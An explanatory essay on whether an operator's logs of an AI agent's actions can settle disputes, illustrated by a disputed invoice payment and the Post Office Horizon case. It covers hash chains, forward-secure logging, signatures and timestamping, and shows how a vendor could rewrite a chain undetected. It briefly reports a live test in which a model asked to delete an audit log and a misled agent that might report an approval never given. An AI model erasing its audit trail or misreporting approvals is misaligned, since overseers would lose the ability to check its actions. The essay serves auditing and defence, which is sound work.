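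In an example from the same paper, the judge depends on whoever keeps the log. A hospital lets doctors open the files of other doctors' patients in an emergency. A central monitor carries out such a request only if the doctor has signed it, and then logs it. The judge reads the log and names every doctor who signed an improper request. This relies on the monitor being honest, which Künnemann and colleagues assume. The signatures would keep a dishonest monitor from inventing a request, but it could delete a friend's request from the log, and the judge would not find it. In the invoice example, the vendor has the monitor's role, and in the dispute over record 7 it is also one of the parties being judged, like the doctors.

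### What PeerReview adds

Haeberlen and colleagues built PeerReview for networks of computers that belong to different organizations. They define an accountable system as one that keeps a tamper-evident record with non-repudiable evidence of what every machine did. They then set two requirements. Misbehavior that affects a correct machine must eventually come to light, and no correct machine may ever end up exposed as faulty. (They call the requirement about misbehavior "completeness", which is a different matter from whether a log contains every event.)

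Each machine logs the messages it sends and receives, and attaches a signed commitment to its log so far to every message. Other machines, called its witnesses, collect these commitments, request the log and rerun the recorded inputs through a reference copy of the software. If the log doesn't match the commitments, or the rerun gives different outputs, the witnesses have proof they can show to anyone, and the machine is "exposed". If a machine fails to answer, it is only "suspected", because a slow network looks the same from outside, and it can clear itself by answering later. The scheme requires that the machine or at least one of its witnesses be honest.

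Rerunning would work well for the vendor's gateway, which compares a payee with a list and should always reach the same answer from the same input. It would work less well for the language model, whose output can vary from run to run. It would not help at all with the manager's approval, because the click is an input. Haeberlen and colleagues give the example of a faulty weather station that reports a light breeze as a heavy gale. The software processes the false reading correctly, so only other evidence, such as a neighboring station, can expose it. Similarly, a gateway that receives a false click and allows the payment has followed its rules.

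The firm may still get its money back if the arbitrator disbelieves the vendor or the contract puts the burden of proof on the vendor. That would settle who pays, but not whether the manager approved the payment. The second question may matter most to the manager, who could lose their job over it. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al.) recommends that an auditor in this position report the claim as undecidable and identify the missing record that would have settled it.

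### The Horizon case

In 2000 the Post Office, which runs Britain's network of post office branches, introduced a computer system called Horizon for sales and accounts. Fujitsu was the hosting operator, running Horizon for the Post Office. Contractors known as subpostmasters ran the branches. At the end of each trading period of four or five weeks, a branch's cash and stock had to match the amounts Horizon computed. If cash or stock was short, the Post Office held the subpostmaster responsible, and it prosecuted many for theft or false accounting.

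A group of 555 subpostmasters sued, arguing that faults in Horizon had caused the shortfalls. The Post Office replied that the system was robust and blamed the shortfalls on the subpostmasters' carelessness, errors or crimes. In *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"* (December 2019), Mr Justice Fraser decided the technical questions, including whether the Post Office or Fujitsu could insert, edit or delete branch transactions without the subpostmaster's knowledge or consent.

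According to Post Office's *Summary of the Horizon Issues Judgment*, Fraser found that Fujitsu could alter, delete and rebuild Horizon transaction data, and apply fixes that might change it, all without the subpostmaster knowing. Its staff had very wide permissions to do so, and nobody effectively audited how they used them. There were no logs of this access before 2009, and from then until 2015 the logs showed only when a user logged on or off. Fujitsu's records were too poor to show reliably how often its staff used these powers, but Fraser estimated about once a day over the system's lifetime. He also found that such access could materially affect branch accounts and sometimes had.

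Post Office documents differ on what its own staff could do to branch data. The summary describes staff as able to alter and delete it, while Post Office's *Group Litigation Update* (2019), from the week before the judgment, limits them to adding transactions while physically inside a branch.

The Post Office had been much less forthcoming in earlier years. Second Sight, a firm of accountants that investigated subpostmasters' complaints, asked whether anybody could edit Horizon records without the subpostmaster's knowledge. The reply is in Post Office's *Horizon Data* (released 2025), a confidential paper from the mediation scheme for those complaints. The Post Office noted that Second Sight had not presented a specific example of a "remotely generated transaction", and added that it would be surprising if one came up. It offered to investigate any suspected transaction that somebody clearly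 identified, at least by date. But the complainants had no means of seeing such a change if it had happened, and their own transaction logs went back only 42 days, and later 60.

By the time of the trial, the Post Office had accepted that Fujitsu had this access, and the dispute was over how often staff had used it and whether it mattered. Computer Weekly reported that the judge found the evidence of Roll, a former Fujitsu employee turned whistleblower, and Godeseth, Fujitsu's chief architect on the Post Office account, extremely useful. Godeseth was the Post Office's own witness, but his evidence damaged its case so badly that its lawyers attacked his accuracy in their closing submissions. *Denialism* (Marshall, 2020) quotes Fraser's view that the Post Office's position amounted to "maintaining that the earth is flat".

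Before the judgment, a Horizon shortfall carried great weight in court. English criminal courts at the time presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it was not, and the people best placed to supply that evidence worked for Fujitsu and the Post Office. After the judgment, a shortfall on the screen no longer showed that money was missing. The cause might be a theft, an honest mistake, a bug or a change made at Fujitsu, and the logs that could have distinguished a Fujitsu change from the other causes were missing or nearly empty. The subpostmasters couldn't rely on the records either, so someone who had been honest and careful for 10 years had no entry that would prove it.

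Much of the judgment concerns bugs, and several of the disputed powers existed to repair faults. The finding that Fujitsu could alter the accounts does not show that its staff did so in bad faith. But the accounts lose evidential weight even without bad faith, because once an operator can make unlogged changes, an outsider cannot tell repairs from other changes.

An £80 loss described in the judgment's appendix shows how an operator's description of a problem can become the official account. A subpostmaster reported the loss in September 2010, and Fujitsu's support staff noted that they could not find any user error. The subpostmaster did not send the transaction details that Fujitsu requested, and the branch's own report could not show corrections more than 40 days old. A support engineer wrote that checking further would require archived data from the audit team, but Fraser found no evidence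 that anyone obtained it. Fujitsu closed the ticket as "no fault in product", which Fraser called misleading. He treated the ticket as evidence of a bug.

Most of what Fraser learned about bugs came from such tickets and from Fujitsu's log of known errors, which engineers wrote for each other. In one entry an engineer states that "there is a bug in the code", but the Post Office told the court that the issue was user error. An operator's own record can therefore be good evidence, especially if employees wrote it before any dispute and it harms the operator's case. The error log was hard to obtain, however. The Post Office denied that it existed, then called it irrelevant, then argued that it could not produce the log because Fujitsu held it. It eventually disclosed 218,000 error records two weeks before the experts were due to exchange their reports.

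In April 2021 the Court of Appeal ruled that the prosecutions before it that had relied on Horizon were an abuse of process, and quashed 39 convictions. The subpostmasters had been punished first, and attributing the fault to the system took nearly two decades.

### What the rules require of record keepers

The EU's AI Act sets logging rules for "high-risk" AI systems, which include certain systems that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness, as well as AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires the provider, the company that develops the system or puts its name on it, to keep any logs it controls for at least six months. Article 26 places the same duty on the deployer, the organization that uses the system. Authorities can ask a provider for its logs,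 but none of the three articles requires the keeper to make alterations detectable or to give anyone else a copy in advance.

These duties do not apply yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which amended the Act in July 2026, moved the start to 2 December 2027 for listed high-risk uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. An agent that only pays a company's invoices would probably not count as high-risk.

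Technical standards may fill in some of the detail. ISO/IEC 24970, on logging for AI systems, reached the final-draft ballot on 28 August 2026. In late September the European standards bodies listed their own logging standard, prEN 18229-1, as under approval. Zhao and colleagues could not read either text, so their comparison of the rules leaves both out. If the European Commission endorses the European standard for this purpose, companies that follow it can presume they meet the corresponding part of the Act. The standard's treatment of tampering could then matter more than the wording of Article 12.

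The AIMS draft goes further than the Act by requiring tamper-evident records, but it is a work in progress and creates no legal duty. Zhao and colleagues also point out that the draft's minimum fields for each record include the action the agent requested but not its details, such as the recipient. A log could satisfy the draft and reveal any later edit, yet record only that the agent asked to make a payment, not which account it asked to pay.

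The most developed of these rules comes from finance. Rule 17a-4 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) covers the records of securities brokers and dealers. It used to require firms that keep these records electronically to store them in a format that nobody could rewrite or erase. Under amendments the SEC adopted in 2022, firms may instead keep an audit trail that records every change and deletion, when it was made and, where applicable, who made it, so that the original can be recreated. The firm must also give its regulator a signed undertaking to supply the records on request. Previously, an outside party with access to the records had to sign it, but now a senior executive of the firm can.

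Unalterable storage prevents later edits, but it also preserves entries that were false when written. How well the audit-trail option works depends largely on who can change the trail. If the same administrators control the records and the trail, the firm is in the same position as the invoice vendor, except that it may be inspected.

| Rule | Logging | Tamper evidence | Independent holder |
|---|---|---|---|
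| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | Yes, for high-risk systems; logs kept at least six months | No | No |
| ISO/IEC 24970 | Yes, this is its subject | Depends on the final text | Depends on the final text |
| prEN 18229-1 | Yes, this is its subject | Depends on the final text | Depends on the final text |
| AIMS draft | Yes, with minimum fields | Yes, by a method that the deployment chooses | No |
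| SEC Rule 17a-4 | Yes, for the records that brokers and dealers must keep | Yes, through unalterable storage or an audit trail | No; an outside party may sign the undertaking, but an executive can sign instead |

### What institutions can do without cryptography

Businesses kept reasonably honest books long before digital signatures existed. Contracts, auditors and criminal law already deal with falsified records for most vendors most of the time, but each works only under certain conditions.

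Separation of duties means that no single person can both commit a fraud and hide it. Companies commonly have one employee approve a payment and another make it, and they store the approval separately. For an agent's log, the engineers who run the gateway would have no access to the log's storage, which a different group would manage. This works if the two groups do not collude and neither reports to a manager who would benefit from an alteration. Somebody must also enforce the restrictions, which Fujitsu did not do. Fujitsu ran the system and the Post Office, a separate company, relied on it, but this separation did little for the subpostmasters because the Post Office had committed itself to the position that the figures were right.

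Hicks, Mavroudis and colleagues (2018) write in *Verifiable Auditing of Access to Confidential Data* that audits deter abuse if they can detect it and harsh punishment follows. One of their examples is British police access to phone and internet records. In 2018, no outside body checked a request when the police made it, but the request and its justification stayed on file for a commissioner, who reviewed such requests later and published a yearly report. Hicks and colleagues ask who should audit and how auditors can know their records are accurate, since an audit of tampered records is worth little.

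Accountants can address part of this problem by writing directly to a company's bank or customers to check that recorded transactions took place and, separately, that the books contain every transaction. The firm's bank could confirm the payment even if the vendor had deleted record 7, but it could not verify an approval it never saw.

The firm could shift the risk to the vendor by insisting on a contract clause that requires the vendor to refund any payment to a new account unless it can produce evidence of approval from outside its own system. EU payment law has a weaker version of this rule. When a customer denies having authorized a payment, the payment provider must show that it authenticated the payment and recorded it correctly, and its record that somebody used the customer's card or login is not necessarily enough. The clause would give the vendor a reason to collect better evidence,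 but a dishonest finance manager at the firm could exploit it by approving a payment to a friend and then denying it. A small customer may not have the bargaining power to get the clause, and a bankrupt vendor can't honor it.

Contracts can also treat a missing record as a breach in itself. Zhao and colleagues recommend that auditors report a lost log separately from their verdict on the agent's behavior, because the loss alone does not show that the agent broke a rule. If the contract set a fixed charge for each missing or unreadable record, the firm would not have to prove what the record contained. Such a clause is easy to add and probably underused.

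In the United States, falsifying or destroying a record to obstruct a federal investigation carries up to 20 years in prison. In a federal civil case, if a party should have preserved electronic evidence but lost it to keep it from the other side, the judge may presume that the evidence was unfavorable to that party or decide the whole case against it.

For the vendor as a company, altering record 7 pays if

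G > p × F

where *G* is what the alteration saves, *p* is the chance of being caught and *F* is the cost of being caught. With *G* at 48,000 euros and *F* at 2 million in fines and lost customers, a chance of detection above 2.4% should be enough to deter a vendor that calculates this way. The engineer whom the company asks to make the change has even less reason to do it. The company keeps the money while the engineer risks prison, and may later testify, as Fujitsu's former employee did. This is the best argument for relying on institutions, and it gets stronger with the number of people an alteration requires.

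On a system like the vendor's, one person can alter a row in a few seconds. The penalty for being caught is already large, so most of the uncertainty is in *p*, the chance of being caught. The twins who deleted about 96 government databases left obvious gaps, and a jury convicted one of them. Changing a single word in record 7 would leave no gap, so someone would have to discover that the row had once been different before the firm could invoke its contract or a prosecutor could invoke the criminal law.

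## What does a record kept by the operator prove?

An ordinary database usually keeps no lasting trace of what a row used to contain, so several of the designs described above link their log records in a hash chain. This adds little overhead and protects well against some people who might alter a log, but very little against the vendor, as the ten invoice records show.

### Building the chain

Let mᵢ be the text of record number i. The vendor's software starts from a fixed value h₀, commonly a string of zeros, and computes a fingerprint for each record in turn:

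hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, i, mᵢ)

It stores each fingerprint next to its record. The latest one, here h₁₀, is the *head* of the chain. h₁₀ depends on h₉, which depends on h₈, and so on back to the start, so this 64-character string commits to all ten records and their order. The formula includes the number i so that a missing record leaves a gap in the count.

An auditor checks the chain by repeating the calculation from h₀ and comparing each result with the stored one, which requires no key. Both sides must write the records in identical bytes, or a harmless change such as a different order of fields would look like tampering. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026), a design for logging agents' actions, uses a strict binary format because JSON, a common text format, does not fix the order of fields or how decimal numbers are written.

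If an employee of the vendor replaces "new account" with "known supplier" in record 7 and changes nothing else, the auditor's calculation for that record no longer matches the stored h₇, and the check fails there. If the employee also corrects h₇, the check fails at record 8 instead, because the software computed h₈ from the old h₇. Correcting h₈ moves the failure to record 9, and correcting h₉ moves it to record 10. Once the employee corrects h₁₀, the last hash, every record passes the check. These corrections take four hash computations, which a laptop finishes in far less than a millisecond.

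The fingerprints in this table are invented and shortened to four characters.

| Record | Original log | Record 7 edited, nothing else | Records 7 to 10 recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 51c8 | 51c8 | 51c8 |
| 7 | e09b | e09b, but the new text gives 3a7f | 3a7f |
| 8 | 7d12 | 7d12 | c604 |
| 9 | b3f0 | b3f0 | 18ae |
| 10 (head) | 4a65 | 4a65 | 92d7 |
| Auditor's check | Passes | Fails at record 7 | Passes |

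The log in the last column is a perfectly valid chain. An auditor who sees only that log can conclude that somebody computed ten fingerprints correctly, possibly this morning. The one useful difference from the original is the head, 92d7 instead of 4a65, and only a person who noted the old head before the change would spot it. (Notarization, the subject of the next section, consists of giving the head to such a person.)

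The vendor's other two options work the same way. To delete record 7, it renumbers records 8 to 10 and recomputes them. To add a false approval, it inserts the approval as record 7, moves the payment to record 8 and recomputes everything from there. The dates inside the records don't prevent this, because the vendor's software writes them too.

Cutting off the end of the log is even easier. Suppose the vendor notices the problem on the evening of the payment, when record 7 is the newest. It can delete that row without recomputing anything, because any beginning of a valid chain is itself a valid chain. The first six fingerprints are still correct, and h₆ was the head that morning. The next day's payments continue from h₆ as usual, and by the end of the month the log contains nine records, none of which the vendor had to repair.

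A hash chain catches a faulty disk, a botched data migration, or somebody who edits a row without knowing how to recompute the rest. It also lets an outsider keep track of a very large log by storing one short string, but someone has to actually do this. Crosby and Wallach, in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009), point out that if the log's keeper knows nobody will audit a given state, it can tamper with that state undetected, so the log is by definition not tamper-evident. A vendor that advertises a tamper-evident log should therefore be able to name who checks it and what they compare it with.

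### Two chains in use

aiAuthZ, the gateway described earlier, adds a row to a single chain for every login check and every decision on a tool call. Each row holds its number, the fingerprint of the row before and its own fingerprint. A built-in function recomputes the chain from the start and reports the first fault, and whether that fault is a gap in the numbering, a wrong link to the previous row or a row whose contents don't match its fingerprint. The log is safe from the agent, which has no access to the database. When Kodathala ran a live test in which a model asked to delete the audit log, the gateway refused.

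Kodathala also states that a privileged user's rewrite of the whole database is "detectable only if the chain head is anchored externally", meaning that somebody has to deposit the head outside the system. The gateway provides a function that returns the current head for this purpose, but it can't make the deposit itself. The protection against a dishonest operator therefore exists only if the operator arranges the deposit.

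aiAuthZ also deals with a conflict between audit and privacy. People may have the right to have their data erased, while deleting a row would break the chain. Kodathala's fingerprints therefore cover a digest of each message and not the encrypted message itself. After a set period, the gateway wipes the encrypted text, leaves the row in place and logs the wiping, and the chain still verifies. The cost appears in a late dispute. The log would still show that the gateway allowed a payment call at a certain time, but nobody could read from it what the finance manager had written. If the firm had saved its own copy of the message, it could compute the fingerprint and compare. Otherwise the chain would be intact and the evidence gone.

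*halo-record* is a small Python package that Brian Kuan, who previously worked at the compliance company Vanta, released in July 2026 for companies that sell AI agents. It runs inside the agent and writes each tool call, model call, data access and approval to a chained file, which customers can check without a key or an account. Kuan told Help Net Security (*Halo-record*) that vendors would adopt it because it helps them close deals, and that users so far were mostly engineers and security researchers trying it out. He invites people to delete a line from the package's demonstration log and see that the report detects the change, which is the case in the middle column of the table above.

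Kuan writes in the PyPI description of *halo-record* that the operator of a recorder can "delete the bad day and re-seal the chain", and the chain stays consistent. Kuan treats this as a problem of completeness, the property that a log contains every relevant event. In Kuan's view, a chain that only the vendor holds still proves integrity, meaning that nobody has edited or reordered the records in it.

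Readers did not accept the distinction when brian_kuan, in *Show HN*, announced the project on the forum Hacker News. One asked why the holder of the chain couldn't equally edit or reorder records and then re-seal it. The holder can, because recomputing the chain takes the same steps after an edit as after a deletion. A chain that only the vendor holds therefore proves neither integrity nor completeness against the vendor. The same reader argued that such a log makes sense only if the vendor publishes its entries promptly. Kuan agreed and replied that regular deposits with an outside party serve this purpose. The package already includes a client for such deposits, and Kuan hopes to sell a hosted service that receives them. Until a customer's vendor uses a deposit service that the customer trusts, the slogan "the audit trail the vendor runs but cannot edit" is false for that vendor.

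### Adding a secret key

The vendor can make the chain harder to recompute by adding a secret. With a MAC, the software computes a tag for every record and stores it alongside:

tᵢ = MAC(k, hᵢ)

A database administrator who can edit rows but doesn't have the key k can no longer repair the chain after an edit. This is an improvement if another team keeps k on a separate machine. It doesn't help the firm much, because the firm can't check the tags without k, and with k it could also make them.

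The vendor's signature doesn't have that drawback, but the vendor can sign an altered log as easily as the true one. According to an agent recorder project on GitHub, "an operator-signed hash chain proves nothing against the operator", because the operator can discard a run, rewrite its events and sign the result.

That is true of a log that never leaves the vendor's server, but slightly too strong in general. Suppose the vendor sent the firm a signed head on the evening of the payment and produces a different chain a month later. If the firm kept the signed head, it can show that the new chain doesn't match, and the vendor can't claim that the firm made the head up. The firm can therefore attribute the conflict to the vendor, which it couldn't do with its exported file because anyone could have typed that file.

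*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), a draft standard format for agents' logs, includes optional signatures on a hash chain to provide non-repudiation. With these signatures, the vendor could not deny having signed a log it had handed over, but it could still have signed a different version earlier and withheld it.

### Keys that the machine destroys

Another approach is to change the key after every record and destroy the old one. Schneier and Kelsey described it in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (1999), following a 1998 conference version, *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*. They assume that the machine keeping the log is probably uncompromised now, but that an attacker may take it over later. The logging machine is only occasionally in contact with a second machine, which is kept somewhere safe and which everyone trusts.

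At the start the logging machine picks a random key a₁ and sends it to the trusted machine in encrypted form. For record i it then does the following:

1. It computes the chain fingerprint hᵢ as before.
2. It computes a tag with the current key, zᵢ = MAC(aᵢ, hᵢ), and stores it with the record.
3. It computes the next key, aᵢ₊₁ = H(aᵢ).
4. It destroys aᵢ.

(The full scheme also encrypts each record under a key derived from aᵢ, so that an attacker can't read old records either.)

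Suppose an intruder takes over the server just after record 10 and finds the key a₁₁. The intruder can write whatever comes next, but changing record 7 requires a new tag z₇, which requires a₇. Computing a₇ from a₁₁ would mean running the hash function backward four times, and nobody knows a practical way to do that even once. The trusted machine still has a₁, so it can compute a₇ and find that the tag on the altered record is wrong. Cryptographers call this property *forward security*, meaning that a stolen key doesn't help anyone forge records written before the theft.

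Ten years later, Ma and Tsudik's *A New Approach to Secure Logging* identified two gaps in the scheme. One is that an intruder can still cut off the end of the log. If the intruder deletes records 7 to 10, the six remaining tags are all valid. The intruder can't add a false record 7, so the log appears to stop there. Schneier and Kelsey expected the trusted machine to notice this at its next contact. Ma and Tsudik reply that the trusted machine doesn't know how many records to expect, because events arrive at irregular times and a shortened log looks much like one from a quiet machine. Schneier and Kelsey have an answer for a log that has been closed, because the intruder lacks the key needed to write the closing entry. But an agent that works all year would have an open log most of the time, unless the vendor closed it and started a new one every day.

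The other gap affects a reviewer who reads the log while it is still on the compromised machine. In the original scheme, the reviewer checks the chain and then asks the trusted machine to confirm only the last tag. Suppose the intruder arrived after record 8 and therefore has a₉. The intruder alters record 7, recomputes the chain to the end, leaves the tags on records 7 and 8, which no longer match, and makes correct tags for 9 and 10. The last tag is valid, so the reviewer accepts the log. The trusted machine detects the change only when it receives the whole log and checks every tag.

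Ma and Tsudik close both gaps by folding each new tag or signature into a single running one and erasing the individual ones. Nobody can then remove record 10's contribution without knowing what it was, so cutting records off the end invalidates the seal on the whole log. Forward security is also available in ordinary software such as the logging program syslog-ng, whose *secure-logging* manual page describes the module that provides it.

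### When the attacker was there from the start

All of this protects records written before a takeover. Schneier and Kelsey write that nothing can protect entries written afterward, because from then on the machine logs whatever the attacker wants. Kelsey wrote in a 2006 email, which Travis H. (2006) passed on in *Interesting bit of a quote*, that such logs "only work if the logging machine is honest when the logs are written".

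The invoice vendor has controlled the log from the start. Its software generated the key a₁ on its own server, so it could have kept a copy, and the firm has no way to check that the key was destroyed. With that copy, the vendor could derive a₇ to a₁₀, recompute four fingerprints and four tags, and produce a log that passes every check and in which the payee was a known supplier. If the firm runs the trusted machine and has already received records 1 to 10, the vendor can no longer change those records undetected, but it can still change any record the firm has not yet received.

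Schneier and Kelsey list a computer whose user intends to "rewrite history" among the possible applications. Their main example is an electronic wallet with tamper-resistant casing, which a bank issues and a customer carries. The customer can't easily read the keys on the device, but the vendor built its own server and can read anything on it.

Bindschaedler and colleagues guarantee nothing about entries written after the moment of takeover, t_c. An intruder takes over partway through the log, but a dishonest vendor is in control before record 1, so their guarantee covers no records until one of the log's fingerprints has left the vendor's control. Crosby and Wallach also distinguish a logger that is honest until it fails from one that should not be trusted from the beginning, and they consider the latter the more realistic threat.

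Forward security is still useful to an honest vendor. If a dismissed employee spends an afternoon attacking the company, as the twins at the government contractor did, and edits last month's entries, the edits will show. The scheme also reveals deletions, but it can't restore the deleted entries.

### Storage that nobody can overwrite

Preventing deletion takes hardware. Schneier and Kelsey suggest writable CDs, write-once disks or a paper printout. They mention that Clifford Stoll once attached a printer to a networked computer to keep its log out of an intruder's reach. A vendor today would more likely rent write-once storage from a cloud company, which blocks overwriting or deleting a file before a date the customer sets. Kodathala lists such storage as one place to keep a log's head. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain and write-once storage together sufficient for a company's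 internal audits.

Write-once storage seems adequate for internal audits, because neither a database administrator nor an intruder can quietly change a record once it has arrived in the store. Crosby and Wallach note in their slides on tamper-evident logging that the security of such products depends on their correct operation. The protection also depends on the settings. Amazon's version has one mode that specially authorized users can override and a stricter one that binds even the account owner, although closing the account still destroys the data.

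The vendor as a company has more ways to alter records than its employees do, because it rents the store. It can hold records back for a day and change them before storing them. It can also open a new account, write the altered log there and present that as the archive, and the firm would have no reason to suspect that an older one existed. The cloud company's creation dates could expose the new account, but that evidence comes from the cloud company, not the vendor, and the firm needs a way to get it.

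The next table shows whether each of three people could change record 7 so that the log the vendor later presents still passes its check.

| Seal | Administrator who can edit rows but has no keys | Intruder who takes over the server after record 10 | Vendor, in control from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash chain alone | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chain with a MAC or the vendor's signature | No | Yes, if the key is on the server | Yes |
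| Chain with keys destroyed after use | No | No, though the tail may disappear | Yes, with a copy of the first key |
| Write-once storage | No, once the record is stored | No, once the record is stored | Yes, by storing an altered log elsewhere |

### Did the finance manager approve the payment?

Even if nobody has altered the log, it may not be enough to answer the arbitrator's question. Suppose a row lists the finance manager's approval of the new account at 10:42. If the row is unaltered, it proves that the vendor's software wrote it at that time. To prove that a person approved something, the row must contain data that only that person could have supplied.

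A click contains nothing that only the manager could have produced. When the manager presses "approve" on the vendor's website, the browser sends a request and the vendor's server writes a row to a database table. The vendor's server also creates the login session that connects the request to the manager. Any program that can send the same request or write to the same table can produce an identical row.

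Under the AIMS draft, a confirmation in the agent's own interface doesn't count until the authorization server has turned it into a grant, partly because a misled agent could otherwise report an approval that the user never gave. IETF's *AI-Auth* (2026), the July version of the draft, suggests that the server send a notification to an authenticator app on the user's phone, so that the user answers over a channel the agent doesn't control. It also says that confirmations in the middle of a task may need more design work, because the protocol behind these notifications lets only the client start the exchange.

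This is a good defense against a misled agent, but it helps the arbitrator only if someone other than the vendor runs the authorization server. Otherwise, the vendor could issue the grant without contacting the manager's phone.

aiAuthZ asks for more than a click, namely a tag made with the user's secret key, but the gateway holds a copy of that key. To forge an approval, the vendor writes the message it needs ("Yes, pay the new account"), picks a random nonce, sets the time to a few minutes before the payment and computes the tag with the manager's key. The message passes every check, as the gateway has no means of telling the vendor's copy of the key from the manager's. The vendor then inserts the message into the log and recomputes the chain.

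Kodathala concedes that the log would not convince an outside adjudicator who distrusts the operator. The gateway's receipts have the same problem, because the arbitrator could check them only by asking the vendor or by holding a key that can also create receipts.

This also hurts an honest vendor. If the manager approved the payment and now denies it, the vendor's only evidence is a tag that it could have made itself. The vendor has as much reason as the firm to want stronger evidence, and Kodathala recommends signatures for anyone who needs proof against the operator.

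### A signature on one payment

Suppose the manager keeps a private key on a phone or a small hardware device, and the key has never been on the vendor's server. The manager signs each approval, the vendor stores the signature with the record, and the arbitrator checks it with the manager's public key. The vendor can still lose or hide an approval, but it can no longer forge one.

The arbitrator must get the manager's public key from the firm or another source that the vendor doesn't control. If the only list of public keys is in the vendor's database, the vendor can create a new key pair, enter the public key under the manager's name and use the private key to sign an approval that the manager never gave. That signature would pass verification against the listed key.

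What the manager signs also matters. In aiAuthZ, the tag covers the user's message, and the later tool call only carries that message's identifier. If the message says "pay this month's invoices", the model picks the payee, and only the gateway's log connects the message to the 48,000 euros. Replacing the tag with a signature would only prove that the manager wanted the invoices paid, which nobody disputes. A broad grant, such as permission to pay known suppliers, has a similar gap, because the vendor's database defines who counts as a known supplier and the vendor could have altered that entry.

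An approval that settles the dispute has to name the payment:

s = Sign(sk, [payee's account number, amount, currency, invoice number, expiry time, nonce])

The nonce and expiry time prevent the vendor from using one approval for two payments. The arbitrator can compare the account number and the amount with the firm's bank statement, which the vendor did not write. European rules for online payments require something similar, although not necessarily a signature. The customer has to see the amount and the payee, and the confirmation code is valid only for that amount and payee.

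Bindschaedler and colleagues likewise recommend that the approval field in an agent's log contain a signature or token that ties the approver to the specific action, "not merely a metadata string". The AIMS draft describes *transaction tokens*, which work for only one transaction and become useless if somebody changes the amount. They protect well against thieves who find a token in a log file. But because a server issues them, they show what that server permitted, and the manager's consent still needs separate proof.

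The account number belongs in the signed text because a supplier's name can lead to the wrong account. A manager could approve a payment to "Huber Metals" without knowing that the vendor database maps that name to a forger's account. Commey describes the same problem with coding agents. Six of them wrote to a project file that was really a link to a file in the user's home directory. The approval window showed the link's name, so users did not see which file would change. Commey's broker works out which file a request will affect, ties the approval to that file and the exact parameters, and lets the agent use the approval only once.

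Signing individual actions takes people time, but perhaps less than expected. Commey's system required eight approvals over 46 ordinary operations. The firm could require a signature only for payments to new payees, which make up one payment in ten in the example.

With such a rule in the contract, the arbitrator can do more than conclude that either the vendor or the firm is misbehaving. If the vendor can't produce a valid signature approving the payment of 48,000 euros to that account, it either paid without approval or lost a document it had agreed to keep, and it owes the money in both cases. If it does produce one, the firm has to explain who used the manager's key.

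### What the signature leaves open

A valid signature proves that a certain key signed certain bytes, but not that the manager understood them. The forged invoice may have looked convincing, and a tired manager may approve the tenth request of the day without reading it. Commey's threat model excludes reviewers who approve a harmful request because its description is persuasive, and a broker could probably do little about that. Bindschaedler and colleagues have the log record the text that the approver saw. This would help an arbitrator judge whether the request was misleading, but the vendor's software also writes that field. If the manager's signature also covered the text, the vendor could not change the wording afterward without invalidating the signature.

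The manager's phone is the other weak point, because it signs whatever its software passes to the key. Malicious software on the phone can display a payment of 480 euros to a familiar supplier and submit a different one for signature. The vendor could do the same if it supplies the signing app. A separate device that shows the account number and amount on its own screen before signing reduces this risk considerably, but it doesn't help if a colleague knows the manager's PIN.

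A manager can truthfully say that they never saw the new account, even though the signature on the approval is genuine. The arbitrator would then need the phone and an expert to examine it.

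## How does notarization by an outside party work?

In notarization, the vendor gives its latest fingerprint to an outside party before anyone has a reason to dispute the log. The outside party usually records only which fingerprint arrived and when. Unlike a notary who certifies a house sale, it usually doesn't read the document or check who is signing it.

### A signed time for one fingerprint

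A timestamp authority is a company or public body that signs fingerprints together with the time. Adams, Cain and colleagues (2001), in *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)*, set out a common format for this, which engineers usually call RFC 3161. Suppose the vendor uses such an authority every evening:

1. The vendor sends the head of its chain, the name of the hash function and a nonce.
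2. The authority checks that the head has the right length for that function and does not examine it further.
3. The authority returns a signed token.
4. The vendor checks the signature and confirms that the token contains the head and nonce it sent.

token = Sign(sk_A, [head, time, serial number, nonce, policy])

Here sk_A is the authority's private key, and the policy field identifies the rules the authority follows. The log itself stays on the vendor's server.

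On the evening of the 48,000-euro payment, record 7 is the newest, so the vendor sends h₇, which was e09b in the earlier table. If the vendor later rewrites record 7 and recomputes the chain, the log still passes its own check. But the arbitrator can detect the change by comparing the log with the token from that evening, because the altered chain gives 3a7f at record 7 and the token contains e09b. The arbitrator can also detect a deleted payment or an inserted false approval, because e09b then appears nowhere in the log.

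This works only if somebody keeps the token. Adams and colleagues forbid the authority to name the requester in the token and do not require it to keep a copy. If the vendor holds the only copy, it can discard it and get a new token for the altered log, although the new token will carry a later date. The firm should therefore get each token the same evening, under a contract that treats a missing or late token as a breach.

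A more careful cheat would request two tokens that evening, one for the true log and one for a log in which record 7 already names a known supplier. The authority would sign both, since it doesn't compare them. The vendor could send the firm the true token and later show the arbitrator the other one. It could even claim that the firm's token has nothing to do with its log, because anyone can get a timestamp for any fingerprint. To prevent this, the contract can require the vendor to sign a statement of its own first:

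c = Sign(sk_V, [name of the log, number of records, head])

The vendor then timestamps c instead of the bare head. This kind of signed statement is called a *checkpoint*. Two different checkpoints for the same log with seven records would show that the vendor had signed two different histories.

The same kind of token also protects the finance manager's signed approvals. Suppose somebody steals the manager's phone and the firm revokes the key on Thursday. The thief could still sign an approval and date it Tuesday. Adams and colleagues describe a remedy, which is to timestamp each signature soon after the signer makes it and later accept it only if the token's time is earlier than the revocation.

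Users still have to trust the authority. Somebody who steals its signing key can issue tokens with any date, and Adams and colleagues conclude that nobody can then trust any token from that key. They suggest getting a second token from a different authority, or having the authority keep a list of every token it issued, which would help tell genuine tokens from backdated ones. Keys also have a limited life, so anyone relying on a token for many years has to timestamp it again before the old signature becomes weak.

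### Proving one record without showing the others

To check record 7 against the month's final head, the arbitrator needs h₆ and the full text of records 7 to 10. That is easy with ten records, but if a million records followed record 7, the vendor would have to hand over all of them, including other customers' records.

A *Merkle tree* solves this by combining fingerprints in pairs. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, define the version that logs of website certificates use. Each record becomes a leaf, and each pair of neighbors becomes a node:

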